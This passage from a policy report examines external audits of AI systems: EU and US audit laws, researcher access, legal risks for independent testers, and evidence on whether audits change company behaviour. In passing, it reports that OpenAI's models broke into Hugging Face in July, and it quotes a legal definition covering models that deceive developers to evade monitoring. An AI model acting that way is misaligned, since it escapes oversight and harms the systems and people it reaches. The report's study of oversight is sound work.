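| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | State officials, who receive reports | – | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State officials, who receive reports | – | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
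| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A private auditor | The company | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027, audits January 2028 |
| US executive order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Federal agencies | The government | None | In effect, voluntary |

The three states define a large frontier developer in nearly the same way, as a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that trained an equally capable model with fewer operations than that would fall outside all three laws.

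For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million under the DSA, $300 million under the AI Act, and $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### Compulsory audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to children or elections. The audit covers the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, but it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot belongs to a service that the European Commission has designated as one of these platforms or search engines.

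The company must give the auditor all relevant data, access to its premises and answers to questions. It chooses the auditor, but the Act limits the choice. The auditor cannot have sold the company related services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It also cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The 12-month limits apply before and after the audit, unlike the AEF-1 checklist on simultaneous employment, but they cover services the auditing firm sells, not job offers to its staff.

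If the verdict is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It has to publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but the regulators get the full text.

Illinois borrowed the idea of a yearly audit and applied it to AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes it as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. In the version that the state Senate first passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the procedure:

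1. The developer hires an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.
2. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.
3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses its internal controls, and discloses its own methods and conflicts of interest.
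4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

The auditor mainly checks the developer against its own "frontier AI framework", a published account of how it manages catastrophic risks. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. The law also refers to materials and never mentions letting the auditor query a model, so an audit could consist entirely of reading documents.

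Two other details weaken it. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it might not exclude a firm such as Accenture, which is tied to Anthropic through a joint business rather than a shareholding. The state also receives only the redacted report, whereas EU regulators see everything. If Illinois officials suspect that a company has removed too much, they will have trouble checking.

### Compulsory access for researchers

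Article 40 of the DSA doesn't order an audit, but it lets researchers investigate a platform that would rather not have them. One part covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts, which companies must let qualifying researchers collect. The other covers internal data and has been usable since October 29, 2025. Researchers can ask for material on how the platform recommends content, for example, or the results of tests of a new feature. The procedure has four steps:

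1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters there.
2. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding, can keep the data safe and will publish the results free of charge.
3. If the applicant and the project qualify, the regulator orders the company to provide the data.
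4. The company has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and must then propose an alternative. The regulator decides.

Unlike the owners in the OpenMined deployments, the company can only object, which removes the easiest way to avoid an embarrassing study.

Researchers have struggled to get public data from platforms. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, in part because X had obstructed researchers, including by banning them in its terms of service from collecting public data themselves. These cases show that companies may resist even when the law is clear, and that the Commission will sometimes punish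 them. They provide little evidence about access to internal data, where a regulator vets each project first.

Article 40 also excludes many auditors. A newsroom like ProPublica would not normally count as a research organisation. Researchers qualify only if they study systemic risks in the EU, so a general interest in how an algorithm works isn't enough. The article also gives no access to the weights or checkpoints of a model whose developer runs no designated service.

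### What regulators can inspect

For general-purpose models, the EU relies on its own inspectors. The AI Office normally starts by asking a developer for information, as it did in August. If the answers are insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

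The evaluation power in Article 92 is the strongest of its kind in the EU or the US, because the developer chooses neither the evaluator nor the questions. But the Act protects the confidential information that inspectors obtain and doesn't require them to publish their findings, so the public could learn less from an Article 92 evaluation than from a voluntary one by METR.

The Code of Practice covers outside evaluators in more detail. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, and Meta has refused. A company that signs agrees to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test such a model. It can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company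 looked for a qualified evaluator early on and couldn't find one.

The second exception could become a loophole, since "qualified" leaves room for argument. The AI Office is therefore developing a system for scoring evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion on October 21. The European Commission says evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, skill in testing models, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked the office to clarify the scoring, including the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The report gives only the AI Office's current views, which may change. If the office gives several evaluators high scores, companies will struggle to claim that nobody suitable was available.

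American states mostly require companies to describe what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, including how far outside evaluators were involved, and tell the state about "critical safety incidents". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents this approach as a way out of a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and gives the state evidence to check them.

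The state will miss a lot of that evidence because of how the law defines an incident. Illinois copied the definition almost word for word, and it has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
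- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A thief could therefore copy the weights of a leading model, and the company would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models caused no known injuries. Only the fourth part could apply, and OpenAI might argue that the models were being tested or that the risk of catastrophe had not risen. An auditor who relied on the state's incident reports might never learn of such an event.

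New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the requirement was dropped after months of negotiation with heavy industry involvement. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely resembles California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that only Illinois, of the three states, requires audits. In July, the New York State Assembly (2026) received a bill to add third-party verification and referred it to a committee.

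A federal executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The order concerns models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the threshold for coverage is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money.

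Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies in the White House Accord have also agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. However, the accord is nonbinding.

### Licensed private verifiers

Several states are considering a system in which the government approves private bodies, usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess AI systems. The non-profit Fathom has promoted the idea. The original version would have given companies that met the verifiers' standards some protection from lawsuits, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

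California has gone furthest. On September 9, 2026, it enacted SB 813, which gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to act on choosing and regulating these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Neither law requires companies to hire one. In a blog post quoted by CIO Dive, OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but considers California's laws a step in the right direction. It has told Congress much the same.

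CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of each draft of the bill. Under an early draft, a developer with a certified model would have entered any lawsuit over injury or property damage with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The summary of the enacted law no longer includes this protection.

Other states are further behind. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* asked a legislative commission to study whether verifiers would work and whether the state could license them, with a report due in November 2026.

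### The bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test | Control over release | Stage |
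|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Every advanced model needs approval | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or external use | Discussion draft |

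The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the bank supervision Amodei took as his model, because it would give evaluators legal authority to be present at AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. However, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the current pace of AI development.

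The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published plan for private auditors, although its sponsor has since revised it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two tiers of requirements in the July version. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would undergo an annual compliance audit and publish a redacted report. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time.

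The verifier would do more than its counterpart in Illinois, judging whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. No outside evaluator today, including METR, has such a way to refer a model to an official who can stop its release.

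Penalties would also be much higher than in the states: up to $1 million per violation per day for skipping an audit and $10 million per day for defying an emergency order. The developer would still hire its own verifier, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. To address this, the bill would require verifiers to be licensed and Congress's auditors to report each year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry.

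The July version of the bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind, and its sponsors' summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed, a developer might be able to satisfy Illinois law by complying with the federal rules, but only if those rules required audits at least as strict as the state's.

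### The legal risks for uninvited auditors

Someone who audits a system without permission has none of these rights and faces three main legal risks in the United States.

The most common obstacle to auditors is a company's terms of service. These often forbid automated data collection, reverse engineering and attempts to get around safeguards, which together cover much of an auditor's work. A company can close an auditor's account without going to court. For example, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. A company can also sue for breach of contract. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over research that relied partly on collecting posts from the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but a small organisation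 might not be able to pay for such a defence.

The second risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence plate database had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. An auditor who types unwelcome questions into an ordinary account therefore faces fairly little risk under the Act. The risk is greater for one who opens a new account after a ban or gets past a technical barrier. NTIA noted in 2024 that the ruling had not fully dispelled researchers' fears. The Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and a test for racial bias may not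 count as security research.

Copyright law can also limit audits. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other faults in generative AI, but the Copyright Office denied the request in October 2024. It reasoned that their difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts, not from this law.

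### The safe-harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy that would give legal and technical protection to people who test AI models in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue these testers or close their accounts if they followed agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting a dangerous flaw before publishing it. To decide who qualifies, a company could let universities or another trusted body vet researchers, or it could let suspended researchers appeal to someone independent.

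Developers have reason to worry about the second promise. From the outside, a researcher testing whether a model will help make a weapon looks just like someone who wants to make one. Anyone caught could claim to be doing research, and checking thousands of such claims would take time. Longpre and colleagues meet part of this objection by basing protection on what people do rather than who they are, and by excluding illegal conduct. Vetting researchers in advance would deal with most of the rest, but would exclude people without an institution behind them. The legal promise is easier to defend, because a company gives up little by agreeing not to sue someone who followed its rules.

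Companies have adopted parts of the idea. Several had already promised not to sue people who reported conventional security flaws, but Longpre and colleagues found that some kept sole discretion over who had acted in good faith. The Code of Practice goes further. Its signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access after a model's release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for their tests or findings. They also agree not to train models on the tests without permission, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

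These terms are good, but they protect only evaluators the company has selected, not uninvited auditors, who need protection most. American whistleblower rules don't protect uninvited auditors either. Wilson Sonsini points out that SB 53 lets certain employees sue a developer that retaliates against them, and the law gives outsiders no equivalent right.

### Should audits become compulsory before there are standards?

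Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but there are no agreed standards yet for auditing catastrophic AI risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that measure what their designers intend are notoriously hard to build, and that experts have reached little agreement on which risks matter most. Miranda Bogen, who runs the center's AI work, told CIO Dive that safety audits are most effective when expectations are defined.

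Opponents of early mandates have a serious case. Without standards, two auditors may reach opposite verdicts on the same company, so the company can look for an auditor who will favour it. Legislators may also write a poor auditing method into law. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's view, New York City's audit rule for hiring tools appears too narrow to have changed much. And since few organisations can audit AI systems, a mandate could push companies towards consultancies that can write a report but can't test a model.

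Waiting for standards also has risks, since they may never develop without practice. American law required companies to publish audited accounts from 1933, before the accounting profession had formal auditing standards. Those standards followed a 1938 scandal in which the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented roughly $20 million of assets. Its auditors had not checked that the inventory existed, because nobody required them to. Both sides of the debate can cite this history. The early audits missed an enormous fraud, but because audits were compulsory, the failure led to better rules rather than the end of auditing.

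The disagreement shrinks once it is clear what an auditor has to certify. An auditor with good access can already determine whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept its logs and told the truth about its results, because these are questions of fact. But the critics are right that a verdict on whether a model is safe enough to release would rest largely on the auditor's own judgment. Illinois mostly requires auditors to answer factual questions. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also called for a judgment on whether a model was safe enough to release, without specifying how anyone should weigh benefits against the risk of a catastrophe.

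A weak audit wastes money and may mislead some readers of the published report. If passing also protects the company in court, as in the early draft of SB 813, a weak audit makes it harder for injured people to win compensation. A legislature can reasonably require audits before the standards are ready, but it should not grant legal immunity for passing them until the standards are ready.

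## Do external audits change what companies do?

Legislators who require audits presumably want safer or fairer AI systems, not just more reports. For an audit to achieve that, four things usually have to happen:

1. The auditor finds a real fault.
2. Publicity or a regulator's notice gives the company a reason to act.
3. The company fixes the fault.
4. Someone outside the company checks that the fix works.

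If each step succeeded 70% of the time, only about 24% of faults would end in a confirmed fix. An audit can also work without any of these steps, for example if a company improves its product because it expects an audit, but outsiders rarely see that happen. The evidence on AI audits is much weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat trial, which measured pollution itself. Most of the evidence on AI audits covers only one or two of the steps.

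### Gender Shades

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Their audit, Gender Shades, used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people, which the usual test sets did not. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

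Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed their method of disclosure from computer security. They sent IBM, Microsoft and Face++ the results in December 2017, with the company names left out, and published the names the following February. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The "gap" in this table is the difference in error rate between the groups for which each product did worst and best:

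| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 points |

The audit very likely contributed to the change at the three named companies, which was large and quick. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, so none could simply train on them, but the published paper contained enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set.

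The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. They also weren't chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because it was promoting its product to the police, and Kairos because it had already responded publicly to the first audit, so it had felt some of the same pressure as the companies named there. With only three named companies and two for comparison, the table can't show how much of the improvement came from being named.

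The repeat test showed why the fourth step matters. IBM had run its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, so anyone who relied on its figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Even a confirmed fix may not extend to other tasks. In 2019 the standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. IBM's attempt to improve also created a consent problem, because it built a more varied set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had no chance to agree to that use.

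In June 2020, after racial justice protests in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. Campaigners and a US senator had cited Gender Shades in letters, so the audit probably helped, but its influence cannot be separated from that of the protests.

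### Which audits led to action?

Gender Shades is the success story people in this field usually cite, but it may not be typical. *AI auditing*, a 2024 review by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, covers 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and audits by journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. The researchers looked for any documented consequence, from a fine to press coverage, and concluded that only some of the audits had led to accountability.

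They judged journalists to have had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to the end of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients, and to a settlement in which the US Justice Department made Facebook stop using a particular tool to target housing advertisements. Campaigners and lawyers also had clear successes:

- The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) got a court to stop algorithmic cuts to the benefits of people with developmental disabilities in Idaho.
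- The British legal group Foxglove helped to reverse an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades.

Britain's data protection regulator, which audits companies itself, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The effect of academic audits, and of most audits by consultancies, was often unclear.

Birhane and colleagues think academics tend to measure a bias and publish a paper, but seldom demand a particular change. Only 14% of the abstracts of their product audits included the word "accountability". The audits with the most effect tended to name a company and ask it for something specific, as Gender Shades did. In several of these cases, the auditors could also take their findings to a court or regulator with the power to force a change, which may matter more than how they framed the findings.

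The ranking of journalists over academics needs some caution. Birhane and colleagues included every academic audit they could find at a set of conferences but only two of the most prominent newsrooms, so they compared ordinary academic work with some of the best journalism. They also credit ProPublica's audit of COMPAS mainly with setting a precedent for later audits, not with changing COMPAS.

### Findings about frontier models

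For the leading general-purpose models, the most systematic evidence comes from Harvard. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, follows up what outside evaluators had found to see whether companies did anything about it. One of its four authors is Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper arguing that black-box access is insufficient. The count narrows in stages:

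| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, describing a credible hazard by the companies' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Of those, findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

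The other 154 findings, or 86%, had no such response. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said publicly that it was responding to the finding. Governments did little better. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

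The 86% figure may overstate how many serious findings companies ignored, because the standard would miss a company that fixed a fault without saying so. Face++ would probably have failed it, because the company said very little about the Gender Shades audit, at least in English, even though its gap fell by 30 points afterward. AI companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since announcing a fix means admitting that the product had a dangerous fault and may show attackers where to look for others like it. Some of the findings were also recent. Microsoft and Face++ each needed about six months to release a new version, so a company that learned of a fault in the summer of 2026 might still have been working on it in November.

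Unacknowledged fixes probably don't explain the whole result, though. For companies to have dealt with even half of the 179 findings, they would need to have made about 65 fixes without public credit, or more than two and a half for each one they acknowledged. That is possible, but it would be odd for companies that publish long safety documents with every major model.

The study is therefore strong evidence about the fourth step and weaker evidence about the third. Outsiders usually can't confirm whether a company has fixed a dangerous fault. The Belfer Center researchers compare this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to respond to their auditors' recommendations. A similar duty to reply to serious findings about AI models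 would take companies little effort and make the next study of this kind much easier to interpret.

### Local Law 144

Microsoft, IBM and the frontier developers were all free to ignore their auditors, but New York City has made some audits compulsory. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must pay an independent auditor to examine it every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two, and compares those rates. The employer must post the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio between the rates, so a tool cannot fail the audit, although other discrimination laws still apply.

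*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that few employers posted audits in the first few months. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

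The researchers could count the employers that complied but couldn't tell whether the rest were breaking the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the CV and interview 30% each, needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool and weights all three equally does not. Each employer makes this judgment itself, and nobody outside can see the weights. Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. A missing report could also mean that the employer had no such tool, had never heard of the law, or had put the report where nobody could find it.

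Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In interviews for a related study, people who work for auditing firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

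An employer's lawyers could easily advise it not to post a bad ratio, because posting one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. So the law gives the employers with the most to fix the strongest reason to avoid publicity. The rules also let employers that share a vendor's tool pool their data, which can hide problems at a single employer, as the totals did in the pymetrics study.

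Regulators could have made up for some of this but did not. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, the official who audits public bodies, of how the city enforced the law up to June 2025. The responsible city agency found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

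The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. Law firms sell this kind of advice, so they have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent. A penalty under Local Law 144 would be better evidence of enforcement.

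Compulsory audits can work when they are better designed than New York's. In Gujarat, they reduced pollution. New York left employers to decide whether they were covered, created no central register of reports, and barely enforced the rest of its law. Illinois has avoided the first of these mistakes by basing coverage on a developer's revenue and training computation, which are much harder to dispute than the weight a manager gives to a score.

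### Audit-washing

Some critics think a weak audit can be worse than none. *Can AI be Accountable?* describes "audit-washing", in which powerful interests use an audit to look accountable without being accountable. For example, Raji and colleagues report that the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed 100% accuracy for all demographic groups under the ACLU's testing method. Even if that was true, it didn't address how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces, which was the subject of legal action in California, Illinois and the EU.

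Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's audit of its hiring software. According to *AI auditing*, HireVue announced that it would stop analysing candidates' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint seems to have done more to change HireVue's practices than the audit it commissioned.

Defenders of limited audits usually argue that these audits still train auditors and leave a record. The evidence from New York on auditor training is mixed. Local Law 144 created work for auditing firms, but their clients were employers, which mostly lease their tools from vendors. Auditors hired by an employer typically can't see the vendor's software or training data, so they get plenty of practice calculating impact ratios but little in finding out why a tool discriminates.

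The stronger part of the case for audits is the record they leave. The comptroller could show that the city's checks were poor only because 32 companies had posted something to check. When one employer deleted its report, other researchers had already archived it. Gender Shades recorded a 2017 baseline for the products it tested, but Amazon's product had no such baseline, so nobody can say whether it was getting better or worse.

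The harm a weak audit does probably depends on what the company can claim based on it. New York's reports are unlikely to have reassured many job seekers, since the students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for one and often gave up. But anyone who read Clearview's marketing could see its "100% accurate" claim. A law could address much of this problem by requiring any company that advertises an audit result to publish the full report next to the claim, including a list of what the auditor did not examine.
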